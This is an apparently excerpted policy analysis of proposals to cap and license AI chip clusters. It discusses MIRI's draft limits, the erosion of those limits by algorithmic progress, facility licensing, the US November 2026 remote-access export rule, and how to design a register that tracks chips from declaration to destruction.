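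The fog analogy supports caution but not any particular number. Someone equally unsure could choose 10²³ FLOP, which would put the limit at one or two H100s, or 10²⁵, which would put it at 160. MIRI stops at 10²⁴ partly because going lower would forbid useful and apparently harmless models, and at 16 H100s partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find. So enforceability has already influenced the number, and critics can reasonably ask for it to carry more weight. Some go further and argue that if a dangerous model needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about a day, no chip limit could be enforced and governments should plan on some other basis.

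### How long a fixed number lasts

MIRI's safety margin mainly allows for progress in algorithms. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI adds that the trend in more recent data "appears to be much faster", but doesn't give a number. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's finding that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once.

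The table shows how different rates would affect a fixed limit. The first rate is Ho's estimate. The other two only illustrate what "much faster" could mean, with 60 as an extreme case.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | 16 H100s would have to become 1 after | 1,000 H100s would have to become 16 after | 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's 5 × 10²⁶ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.8 years | 5.7 years |
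| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 1 year | 18 months |

A regulator that starts with a high limit will therefore soon need a low one. At the slowest of these rates, it would have to lower a limit of 1,000 H100s to 16 within four years to maintain the same protection.

Even the two years that an unmonitored owner supposedly needs for a banned run would shrink. At a threefold improvement each year, an owner who waited a year before starting could train an equally capable model in eight months, finishing four months sooner than one who started immediately. MIRI says that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected, but a sensible violator would wait and do a shorter run.

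MIRI's plan depends on research restrictions to slow all this down, but MIRI expects an agreement to take one to two years to come into effect, and progress would continue in the meantime. At Ho's rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. This is a good reason to set the limit below current models, and it also allows a rough test of the critics' position. The test assumes that models at the 2025 frontier are safe, that algorithms improve for two more years and then stop, and that the limit should be low enough that an unmonitored owner would need two years to reach that frontier. The limit could then be about 900 H100s if algorithms improve threefold a year, about 80 at tenfold and 2 at sixtyfold.

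On these assumptions, a limit of 16 is overcautious if Ho's estimate is right and defensible if progress is much faster. The assumptions are optimistic, since a ban on research probably wouldn't work perfectly and later frontier models may be more dangerous than those of 2025. But they suggest that the dispute depends on the rate of progress, which researchers can measure. A government considering such a limit should get a good estimate of that rate before arguing about the number of chips.

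Because the limit is in H100-equivalents, faster chips don't let an unmonitored owner do more computation. But the limit becomes harder to enforce because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the same computing power fits into a smaller building each year, and better methods for training over slow connections make scattered chips more useful.

### One limit or several

With a single limit, an owner with 17 H100s has the same basic duties as one with 17,000. A law could instead set three thresholds, requiring registration above the lowest, requiring a licence above the second, and banning clusters above the highest. A company with 200 H100s in its basement might then only have to register.

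Whether registration is enough again depends on the training limit. Those 200 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, quite possibly before an inspector had visited, so a state that adopted MIRI's training ban could not rely on registration alone. If the state banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the company would need 16 years to reach the limit, and registration would probably be enough.

Registering small clusters also makes it easier to lower the licensing limit later. If the government has registered everyone with more than 16 H100s but licenses only those with more than 1,000, it can reduce the second number to 100 and write to the affected owners the same day. Without the register, it would have to find them first. MIRI's draft has a weak version of this below its own limit. States must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, which Scher and colleagues interpret as sales of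 more than one H100-equivalent, but owners below the limit don't have to register.

The case for banning the largest datacenters is that monitoring doesn't help if an owner, or its government, decides to break the rules openly. A datacenter with 100,000 H100s could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in about two months, while one with 10,000 would need 19 months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that allowing large datacenters leaves less time to stop a government that breaks the rules. They accept the risk because they want people to keep using existing AI models, which takes a lot of chips, and they would rely on inspectors and the ability to shut a site down. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre put less weight on this, though a cap on each cluster achieves little if the same owner can build ten side by side.

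Scher and colleagues also consider phasing in the limit. In their example, every datacenter with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the rule in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. Governments are likely to find datacenters in the same order. But the owners of small clusters, which are the easiest to hide, would get the longest warning.

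### Who can change the number

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any such threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Given the rates above, a mechanism that takes several years would probably be of little use.

MIRI's draft includes a fast procedure for changing the size limit. Normally, the Director-General, who heads the coalition's technical body, proposes changes to definitions, and any member of the Executive Council (initially the US and China) can veto them. But if waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the size limit, the training limits, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus, so either government could let it lapse.

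Thirty days is long enough to stop a training run but too short to move many chips. If the Director-General cut the limit from 16 to 8 on 1 March, a company with two H100 servers would then have a covered cluster. Except in emergencies, Article V requires 14 days' notice and an approval before anyone transfers AI chips, so the servers could leave around the middle of the month at the earliest. If the Council then failed to agree to the cut, the old limit would return at the end of March and the company could bring the servers back. Article V gives owners 120 days to consolidate when the agreement first takes effect, but gives no such period to owners whom a later cut brings in. A better emergency power might require these owners only to register, and perhaps to switch their chips off, until the Council had decided.

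Within one country, a regulator could act at least as fast if the legislature gave it the authority. The US Commerce Department released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, three days before it took effect, and National Law Review reports that the public could comment for 60 days afterwards. But that rule was an export control, and under a domestic licensing law the regulator might have to give owners notice and a hearing first.

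Rules that officials can adopt quickly are also easy to withdraw. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule less than two years after its publication, as Holland & Knight explain, and Executive Order 14110 lasted only fifteen months. A company deciding whether to move its servers into a rented datacenter would want to know that the limit will still exist in three years. A legislature could give it some assurance by writing the limit and a maximum number into statute, letting the regulator lower the number, and giving newly covered owners a fixed period to comply. It could also schedule annual reductions that take effect unless the regulator finds that algorithms have stopped improving. Owners could then plan for the lower number, and the rule would no longer weaken if the regulator did nothing.

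## Licensing the facilities

The authority can learn from a register that a building holds 2,000 H100s. If it also licenses the building, it can decide who is responsible for the chips, what conditions they must meet, and when the chips must stop running.

Suppose a property company owns that building. An investment fund owns 1,800 of the chips, and a cloud company runs them and rents them to 60 customers. The other 200 belong to the company that used to keep them in its basement and moved them here to comply with the rule.

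### Who holds the licence

The property company can let inspectors in or cut the electricity, but it may not know what the servers are doing. The cloud company knows its customers and can stop a job. The fund can sell the chips or send them elsewhere, though its staff have probably never seen them.

US officials faced the same problem with an export programme for foreign datacenters. In January 2025 they decided that the owner of the chips should apply, and that any other company operating them needed an authorisation too. Ownership matters a lot in export control because the main worry is where the chips end up, but the operator matters more for a rule about training.

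A domestic law could create two kinds of licence, one for sites and one for operating clusters. The property company would hold the site licence, which would cover access, security and power. The cloud company and the company with 200 chips would each hold an operating licence. The fund would only have to register its chips and get permission to move them. A large cloud company that owned both the building and the chips could apply for both licences at once. Two licences mean more paperwork than one, but the authority could then punish the cloud company without closing the building.

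### Conditions on the site

Scher and colleagues give an example of adequate access: inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. This would rule out very remote sites, but it would be too slow to interrupt a violation at a large cluster, since 100,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. The 200 chips from the basement would need about two months, so inspectors arriving within 12 hours would have ample time to intervene.

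Large sites therefore need inspectors or monitoring equipment on site at all times. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless a government inspector is present. A 16-chip limit might cover 3,000 to 9,000 sites worldwide, so two inspectors at each would mean 6,000 to 18,000 people. Consolidating the chips into fewer sites would reduce that number, as would cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. In a datacenter, a tamper-evident camera can show that nobody has removed a server or changed the cables, but not what the chips are computing.

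The draft allows conditions to differ between sites. A datacenter that once trained frontier models might get closer monitoring than one that never did. A military or intelligence site might get more automated equipment and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other owners may find this unfair. Different conditions could also put the weakest physical checks at sites whose owners are best able to hide something.

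The draft's preference for keeping AI chips apart from unrelated computers follows the 1991 START I arms treaty, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites. A licence could achieve much of this separation by requiring a locked cage around the AI servers instead of a separate building.

The draft says little about protecting the site against thieves or disloyal staff. The Data Center Validated End-User programme, which the US created in 2024 to speed up exports to trusted foreign datacenters, went into much more detail. Applicants had to describe their physical barriers, who could get past them, how they vetted staff, how they logged activity, and how they would keep out equipment from prohibited suppliers (Federal Register, 2024). A domestic licence could copy most of these requirements.

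The proposals include identity checks on customers and declarations of the jobs that the chips run. An authority would probably want both, because it would need the declarations to know what a customer is training and the identity checks to spot a customer that has split a large job across several sites.

### Approving large training runs

Under MIRI's draft, a developer needs permission to start any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The state first reports the run to the coalition's technical body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the computation. Officials examine the data under supervision, with every access logged. Inspectors from the US and China then check in person that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Each must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes.

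The technical body also agrees in advance on small changes the developer may make during the run. It can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. It can authorise exceptions, including a presumption of approval, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Approving each run individually could be a lot of work. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in under three hours, so a busy cluster could finish eight such runs a day, each requiring two signatures. Within one country, a single inspector could sign, and a regulator could approve a series of similar runs together. But if officials have to read all the code and data, 10²² FLOP is probably too low a threshold for individual approval.

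The developer is often a tenant with no licence of its own, so the law would need to forbid the operator from starting a run above the limit until the tenant produces its approval. The operator would also need to estimate the size of the run. It can calculate a maximum from the number of chips and the hours rented, without looking at the tenant's code.

### How long a licence lasts, and what happens when it stops

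MIRI's draft requires facilities to be declared rather than licensed, so its conditions apply for as long as the chips are there. A national licensing law could set a fixed term. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a three-year licence would cover much of the life of one set of hardware. Lenders would prefer a longer term, since the building and its power supply last for decades. A long site licence combined with a shorter operating licence might suit both timescales.

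If the cloud company hides a training run and the authority suspends the whole site, the company with 200 chips has to stop using them too, even though it did nothing wrong. It can't move them back to the basement, because they would then be a covered cluster in an undeclared place. Under the draft, it would normally have to find another declared facility with room and go through the 14-day transfer procedure. An ordinary cloud customer could try to rent elsewhere the same day.

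The contracts that lawyers recommend would leave customers with much of this risk. Katten's advice on the US export rule of November 2026 suggests that datacenters write suspension and termination rights into their customer contracts, and that lenders add to the events that count as a loan default. Each measure makes sense for the party it protects, but if a suspension triggered a default, a closure of a few weeks could become permanent.

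The authority should therefore be able to suspend part of a licence. Officials could revise, suspend or revoke status under the Data Center Validated End-User programme "entirely or in part". MIRI's draft similarly lets the technical body pause one run or one class of runs. In the example, the authority could stop the guilty customer's jobs, bar the cloud company from training while it kept serving finished models, or appoint another company to run its chips. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, does something like this last option when it moves a failed supplier's customers to another supplier. Computing is harder to hand over than electricity because the new operator also needs the customers' data and software.

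The draft would still require the authority to switch everything off whenever inspectors can't get enough assurance, even if nobody has broken a rule. A statute should say whether blameless tenants then receive compensation. They put their chips in the building because the law required it, so they have a better claim than most businesses inconvenienced by a regulator.

### The US rule of November 2026

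The existing law closest to a licensing scheme for datacenters is the US rule on remote access to advanced chips, which the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026. It covers exports and foreign datacenters but not possession of chips within the United States, so a company in Ohio can buy 2,000 H100s from an American seller and run them there without a licence under it.

The US had already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but according to National Law Review, they could apparently still rent them, and datacenters grew up in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries to serve these customers. The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a datacenter if it knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to certain companies. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its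 headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

Computing counts if the datacenter provides it "to or for" one of these companies. Holland & Knight explain that this includes renting to a customer elsewhere that trains, helps to train or supplies models for a Chinese company. A datacenter that takes on such business after the chips arrive needs its own licence. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original shipment.

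A smaller datacenter can also need a licence under an older rule. Suppose a site in Thailand has 500 H100s, well below 12 million TPP, and rents 300 of them to a Chinese company. The Commerce Department says an October 2023 rule already covers chips sent to a datacenter where such a company uses more than half the computing, and it advises violators to report themselves. National Law Review is sarcastic about this, because the 2023 rule never expressly mentioned rented computing.

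The supplier must obtain records of how the datacenter checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the datacenter doesn't provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the problem before shipping. The Associated Press (2026) summarises this as a requirement that overseas datacenters identify their end users. The Commerce Department thus leaves much of the checking to private sellers, who lose a sale if a datacenter refuses to cooperate. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register took a similar approach to certain chip sales to China, allowing them only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

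The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt, but the exporter must then report every month. According to National Law Review, each report names the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The rule treats the United Arab Emirates separately, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

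**Exemptions.** Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, doesn't count toward the trigger if the supplier files the required information. A system that also generates text or images doesn't qualify. Katten points out that this exemption contradicts the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommendation systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten advises confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it.

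**Existing arrangements.** A datacenter that was already providing this much computing to the listed companies has 90 days from the rule's effective date of 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. This only delays the licence requirement, although Greenberg Traurig calls it grandfathering. The datacenter must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied, and officials decide applications case by case. Shipments already on their way on the publication date could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

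The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and that the department had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The House has passed such a bill, but the department issued its rule without waiting for Congress to finish. A government that wanted to license domestic clusters would need a statute that covers possession and use, and should not stretch export law in the same way.

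The rule also depends more on who uses the chips than on what they use them for. A Chinese insurer that rents 1,000 H100s to process claims can trigger it, while a German company training a very large model on the same chips does not. A domestic authority worried about dangerous training could copy the customer checks, but it would also have to find out what the customers were running.

### The programme that it abolished

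The Data Center Validated End-User programme came closer to licensing a facility, though it too applied only abroad. Once officials approved a datacenter, suppliers could send it chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The programme was optional, and a datacenter that failed to get approval could still apply for ordinary licences.

Besides the security plans, applicants had to list their current and potential customers, disclose any business with parties on US sanctions lists, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Their government had to give assurances about how they would use the technology. A committee from several departments then examined the application and could add conditions, such as a limit on how much computing the datacenter could sell to countries of concern. Approved datacenters reported every six months on their chips, their customers and what each customer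 used the computing for. They couldn't pass chips to another company in the same country or move them to an unapproved site of their own.

The Commerce Department expected only about ten applications. It cited an estimate of 29.4 minutes per submission, which is a figure for its licensing forms in general. That can't be realistic for this form, because a datacenter would need longer just to list its customers.

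In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the programme in two. Companies from the US and its close allies could seek a single approval for datacenters in most of the world. Other companies needed a separate approval for each country and faced a cap on their chips in each one. The November 2026 rule removed both versions. An older Validated End-User programme, which isn't specific to datacenters, remains.

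The table compares the abolished programme with MIRI's draft and the current rule.

| | Scher and colleagues | Data Center Validated End-User | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | States declare the facilities | A foreign datacenter that wants faster imports | The supplier, or later the datacenter |
| Inspection | Continuous, on site | On-site reviews by US officials | Suppliers obtain records of customer checks |
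| Information about use | Operators may have to declare their jobs | Customers and what they use the computing for | Who owns or controls the customers |
| Large training runs | Inspectors approve each one in advance | No separate approval, but officials could limit sales of computing | No separate approval |
| Regular reports | Every 90 days | Every six months | Monthly, for exempt sales to US-owned recipients in five countries |

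### What laboratories' experience suggests

The US already licenses some sites based on what they hold, regardless of what the owner intends to do with it. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory has to register before it can possess anthrax, Ebola virus or any of several dozen other dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme jointly. Registration works much like a licence. It lasts up to three years, covers particular agents in particular rooms, and requires a named official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and inspectors can arrive without notice. The most dangerous agents require extra security.

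The registration rules include practical exemptions. A scientist can keep small quantities of some toxins without registering, and a chip law could similarly exempt the owner of a few H100s. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample doesn't need to register if it reports the finding and destroys or transfers the sample, normally within seven days. A chip law could allow a similar period for someone who acquires a cluster through an inheritance or by buying a bankrupt company.

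Registration has measurably burdened research. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and others compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. They found that each paper took roughly two to five times as much US research funding as before, and that more scientists left the field. Part of the increase in funding per paper may have come from the surge in biodefence spending after the 2001 anthrax attacks, since money spent on new laboratories doesn't produce papers immediately. But the total number of papers and researchers grew, and the work did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, although Dias and her colleagues had expected it to.

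Chips should be easier to license than pathogens in one respect, because the owner of 200 chips can use them over the internet from anywhere, while every scientist who works with anthrax needs a secure room nearby.

For more than a decade, the programme's inspectors failed to notice that Dugway Proving Ground, a registered US Army site, was sending out live anthrax in samples that were supposed to be dead. The problem came to light in 2015, when a private laboratory found that one sample was alive. Two years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the programme for lacking full independence, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that it regulates. A chip authority would have the same conflict if it belonged to a department with large AI clusters.

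### Does licensing favour the largest companies?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2023 essay that licensing AI is neither feasible nor effective. They were writing mainly about licences to build or release models, but they extended the argument to datacenters in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that monitoring datacenters becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, and that malicious actors can ignore a licensing requirement. They also warned that such policies reduce competition, and that if everyone relies on a few models, one flaw can affect everyone.

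Their point about cost holds for any fixed size limit, which is why MIRI would also restrict research. A facility licence is harder to ignore than a software licence because the violator needs hardware, power and space. Getting these is a serious obstacle for someone running 100,000 chips, but not much of one for someone running 20.

The effect on competition is a bigger problem for a datacenter-only rule than for most licensing, because the rule sends small owners to larger sites. Many compliance costs are the same whatever the size of the cluster. If a compliance officer and the required security plans cost $300,000 a year, a company with 100,000 H100s pays $3 per chip each year, while one with 200 pays $1,500, or about 5% of the chip's purchase price. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given large companies a further advantage, since one approval could cover datacenters in dozens of countries.

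The chip makers' trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule imposed worldwide licensing on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". SIA would probably dislike most such rules because its members make money from selling chips, but this complaint is fair. One remedy is to make the duties depend on size.

The authority could base monitoring requirements on how quickly a cluster could complete a forbidden run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, so continuous monitoring makes sense. A cluster of 100 would need 117 days, and an inspector checking reliable records every month would have several chances to catch the run. This works if the state only bans the largest runs. If it also wants to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, monthly inspections aren't enough, because 100 chips can reach that threshold in 28 hours.

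Shared buildings would also help. The company with 200 chips wouldn't need its own cameras or guards if the property company provided them for the whole site, and a tenant that only rents computing would need no licence. But sharing would give whoever controls the licensed buildings a lot of power over the companies that depend on them. A cloud company that develops its own AI could refuse to house a competitor's chips, charge it too much, or learn about its plans from the jobs it has to declare.

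The law could require licensed sites to accept any lawful tenant at published prices, and let tenants declare their jobs directly to the authority. These duties would be most useful at sites that already rent out space. A large cloud company that fills its buildings with its own servers could truthfully say it had no room, so guaranteed access would help little unless someone had built enough space for the chips the rule displaced. Dias's finding that research didn't concentrate is only mildly reassuring, because laboratories depend largely on public grants. Cloud companies compete on price, and the largest can spread their costs over far more chips.

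## Building and running the register

An authority that licenses a building for 2,000 H100s needs to know, two years later, whether the same 2,000 are still there. Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires each state to send the coalition's technical body a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and an updated one at least every 90 days after that. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available".

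The record that a national authority sends abroad doesn't have to include who owns the chips, who operates them or whether they work. The authority would need all of this to enforce its licences, so it would probably keep a longer record for its own use.

### One chip from declaration to destruction

To register a server with eight H100s that was already running when the law took effect, the operator uses ordinary management software to read the chips' serial numbers. It sends them to the authority with the address, the server's position and a description of its network links. An inspector later visits and checks the list against the hardware.

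Printed labels aren't enough for this check. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, describes a US smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. Newer chips can be identified more reliably. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, as saying that modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically. The chip signs a message with a secret key, and the inspector checks the signature. This requires a working chip that is switched on, so the inspector still has to examine boxed and broken chips by hand.

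If the owner sells the chip, moving it requires approval and 14 days' notice. Inspectors can watch the move, and the technical body can demand records of everyone who handles the chip on the way. For a few days neither site has the chip, so the register needs an "in transit" status that ends only when the buyer confirms delivery.

A registered chip could drop off the register with official approval if it is sold to a buyer below the size limit, because such buyers don't have to register. According to the notes of If Anyone Builds It, the draft doesn't register every chip because few loose ones should remain once states have catalogued the clusters, and whistleblowers could help expose new clusters. This may be true at first, but every sale to a small buyer adds more loose chips. It would be safer to keep each chip on the register until it is destroyed, and to ask small owners only to report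 a sale or a change of address.

Repairs are more common than sales. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta said that faults in chips or their memory interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s roughly 200 times. At that rate, a site with 512 chips would have about 40 such faults a year, though a restart fixes many of them. Sending a chip away for repair is a transfer, so the 14-day rule applies. The draft's emergency exception covers only safety and security. An authority could approve a repair depot in advance and let operators send chips there with same-day notice. Suppliers often return a different chip, which needs a new entry in the register. The old entry must stay open until somebody accounts for the original chip.

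If nobody can repair the chip, it stays in the count until the technical body receives a destruction certificate. The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an annex.

### A sample entry

The table shows a possible entry in a national register for an invented site with 512 H100s, in a country where the agreement took effect on 1 January. The ownership and status fields are additions to MIRI's list.

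| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Location | Northgate Datacenter, Hall 2, with address and coordinates |
| Responsible companies | Holder of the site licence, operator of the cluster, owner of the chips |
| Chips | 512 NVIDIA H100 SXM, in 64 servers of eight |
| Capacity | 512 H100-equivalents, 40,960 GB of accelerator memory |
| Serial numbers | 512, listed by server and rack |
| Connections | 400 Gbit/s per chip between servers; one 100 Gbit/s line to the outside |
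| Status | 512 working, none broken, none in transit |
| First declared | 1 May |
| Next update due | 30 July |

At each update, the authority can check the total with simple arithmetic:

Chips now = chips at the last update + arrivals − departures − certified destructions

Suppose the owner sells 16 of the servers, and ten of the remaining chips later fail.

| Date | Event | Chips on site | Working | Broken |
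|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | First declaration | 512 | 512 | 0 |
| 3 June | Notice of the sale | 512 | 512 | 0 |
| 22 June | 128 chips leave for another declared facility | 384 | 384 | 0 |
| 8 July | Ten chips fail | 384 | 374 | 10 |
| 30 July | Regular update | 384 | 374 | 10 |
| 14 September | The operator destroys the ten chips under supervision | 374 | 374 | 0 |
| 28 October | Regular update | 374 | 374 | 0 |

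The buyer's entry goes up by 128 when the servers arrive, so the country's total falls only by the ten destroyed chips.

If the buyer confirms only 120 chips, the register will still list eight serial numbers as in transit, and the authority can question the seller, the carrier and the buyer. If the operator throws the ten failed chips away without telling anyone, an inspector will count 374 chips where the register lists 384.

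A substitution is harder to catch. The operator could report ten working chips as broken, hide them, and destroy ten dead chips from somewhere else in their place. The totals would still balance, so the inspector would have to notice that the serial numbers were wrong, and a dead chip can't sign a message to prove which one it is. This makes disposal one of the easier times to cheat. Inspectors could make cheating harder by testing chips soon after the operator reports a fault and sealing the failed ones in a cage until they are destroyed.

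The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps similar accounts for uranium and plutonium, and calls any difference between the records and the physical inventory "material unaccounted for". A plant that processes powders and liquids rarely gets a difference of exactly zero, because no measurement is perfect. Chips can be counted exactly, so even one missing chip needs an explanation.

The register, updated every 90 days, would not reveal an illegal training run. The original 512 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days, so they could complete three banned runs between updates, which monitoring has to catch. Ninety days is also too long for some changes that the register ought to record. For example, an operator whose cluster is approved only for inference because its cables are slow could install fast ones the day after an update. The draft requires advance notice of moving chips but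 not of rewiring them, and a national law should require both.

### Counting chips, servers or sites

A register of sites would be the smallest and cheapest, but an operator could take half the chips out of a building and the register's entries would stay the same. A register of servers would show that change, and for the sample site it would need only 64 entries, compared with 512 for a register of individual chips. Chips normally move in whole servers, but a register of servers wouldn't show if someone removed a chip from its server. The number of chips in a "server" also varies. It can be eight or, in the GB200 NVL72, 72.

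Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for datacenters. They argue that distributed training lets many datacenters act as one, that secret datacenters may be hard to detect, and that chips come through a narrow supply chain. They would also monitor datacenters, but expect chip records to be more reliable.

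The extra entries shouldn't cost much, since software can list the serial numbers. American states already register more than 280 million vehicles. Most of the expense would come from sending inspectors to verify the entries, and they can check a sample. A sensible register would list each chip under its server and each server under its site, so that inspectors could count servers on most visits and open a few to check the chips.

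### National registers and an international one

MIRI's draft binds states, not companies, so a national authority has to collect the entries first. Nuclear safeguards work the same way. Operators keep accounts, a national system collects them, and the state reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the reports on site.

A state could alter the entries before sending them. Comparing records of international transfers gives some protection, because both governments have to report the same serial numbers. Surprise visits also help. But a state can leave out an entire site and still produce a consistent register if it never trades chips from that site. Inspectors therefore also need independent ways to look for missing chips, such as checking sales records.

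Governments may also refuse to hand over so much detail. In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a solution for declarations of nuclear warheads that could also work for chips. The state calculates a short code from each entry and a secret random number, and hands over only the codes. Nobody can work out the entry from its code, but if the state later changes even one serial number, the code will no longer match. When inspectors choose a site, the state reveals the site's entry, and the inspectors check it against the code and the hardware.

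The technical body couldn't add up sealed entries or look for suspicious patterns in them, so states would probably have to declare their totals openly. Inspectors would also need enough information to choose a site. None of this is necessary within one country, since the authority can demand the full entry.

### Who can read it, and how to protect it

A competitor could use the entries to work out how much training a company can do, which chips it has stopped buying and where it plans to expand. If the entries named tenants, the competitor would also have a customer list. Each operator should see only its own entry, each tenant only the part about its own chips, and each inspector only the entries for the sites they visit. The authority could publish national and regional totals, as long as each total covers enough sites that readers can't guess the figures for any one of them.

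Foreign governments are a more difficult case. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that consolidation would make the chips easier for other states to disable, since the threat would deter cheating. But the governments supplying the coordinates would see that they were also supplying a list of targets. The START I treaty dealt with a similar problem by putting coordinates and site diagrams in a separate classified agreement. Secrecy matters more for small sites, which thieves might never find without the coordinates, than for the largest AI datacenters, many of which are already publicly known.

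Officials can also expose a register by accident. In June 2022 California's Department of Justice launched an online firearms dashboard that let visitors download personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons. A chip register does not need to give the public access to individual entries, and keeping customers' names in a separate database would limit the damage from a leak.

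Someone who could alter entries would be more dangerous than someone who could only read them. A corrupt official might mark 100 chips as destroyed and then help sell them. The authority can guard against this by never overwriting an entry, requiring two people to approve each destruction, and regularly comparing its copy with those held by operators and the technical body. It also needs a paper procedure for when the register is down. Otherwise, an attack that took it offline would stop every repair and sale in the country.

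### The register of radioactive sources

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run the National Source Tracking System since 2009. It covers the more dangerous sealed radioactive sources, such as those in cancer clinics and food-irradiation plants. About 1,400 licence holders have tens of thousands of these sources.

The manufacturer must give each source a unique serial number. Anyone who makes, sends, receives, dismantles or disposes of a source must report it by the end of the next business day. The sender and the receiver both report a transfer, so an unmatched report shows that a source may be missing. Licence holders must correct mistakes within five business days of discovering them. Every January they must compare the sources they hold with the register, resolve any differences, and confirm by the end of the month that their records are correct.

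A chip register could copy nearly all of this. Next-day reports would keep it much more current than MIRI's 90-day updates, and operators would only have to report when something happened. But the NRC knows who should be reporting because owners of these sources already need licences, and a new chip authority would lack that advantage.

The system's main gap is that it leaves out Category 3 sources, which can be as little as a tenth as radioactive as the weakest sources it tracks. In 2022 investigators from the Government Accountability Office used shell companies and forged licences to buy Category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two vendors. The investigators refused the deliveries, but a buyer who made several such purchases could accumulate enough material to fall under the stricter rules. Someone could also build up a large stock of H100s by buying them in lots of eight, which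 is another reason to keep small lots on the register after a sale.

### The EU's datacenter database

The EU database covers datacenters with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment, or roughly 390 H100s at 10.2 kW per eight-chip server. That would include the sample site but not a company with 200 H100s on its own premises. Operators report their energy and water use, waste heat, and computing and storage capacity, but they don't have to report how many AI chips they have. The first reports were due in September 2024, and reports have since been due each year by 15 May.

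The European Commission's first assessment, in 2025, found that only about a third of the datacenters it believed to be covered had reported. This was probably partly because EU countries had until October 2025 to write the underlying directive into national law, so many operators had little risk of a penalty. The database also had no licensing system behind it. A chip register that started with the same response rate would miss about two thirds of sites, which might well include those with something to hide.

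EU countries can collect the reports through national systems that pass them on. The Commission must keep figures for individual datacenters confidential and publishes only national and EU totals. This gives operators a lot of protection, but outsiders can't check whether a particular datacenter has reported. A chip authority could publish a list of registered sites without saying what they contain, at least for sites that are already public knowledge. Neighbours and employees could then point out sites missing from the list.

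### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is preparing a law that would collect some of the same information. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that companies planning datacenters would have to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of GPUs they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government wants to stop companies from importing restricted American chips legally and then sending them on to China.

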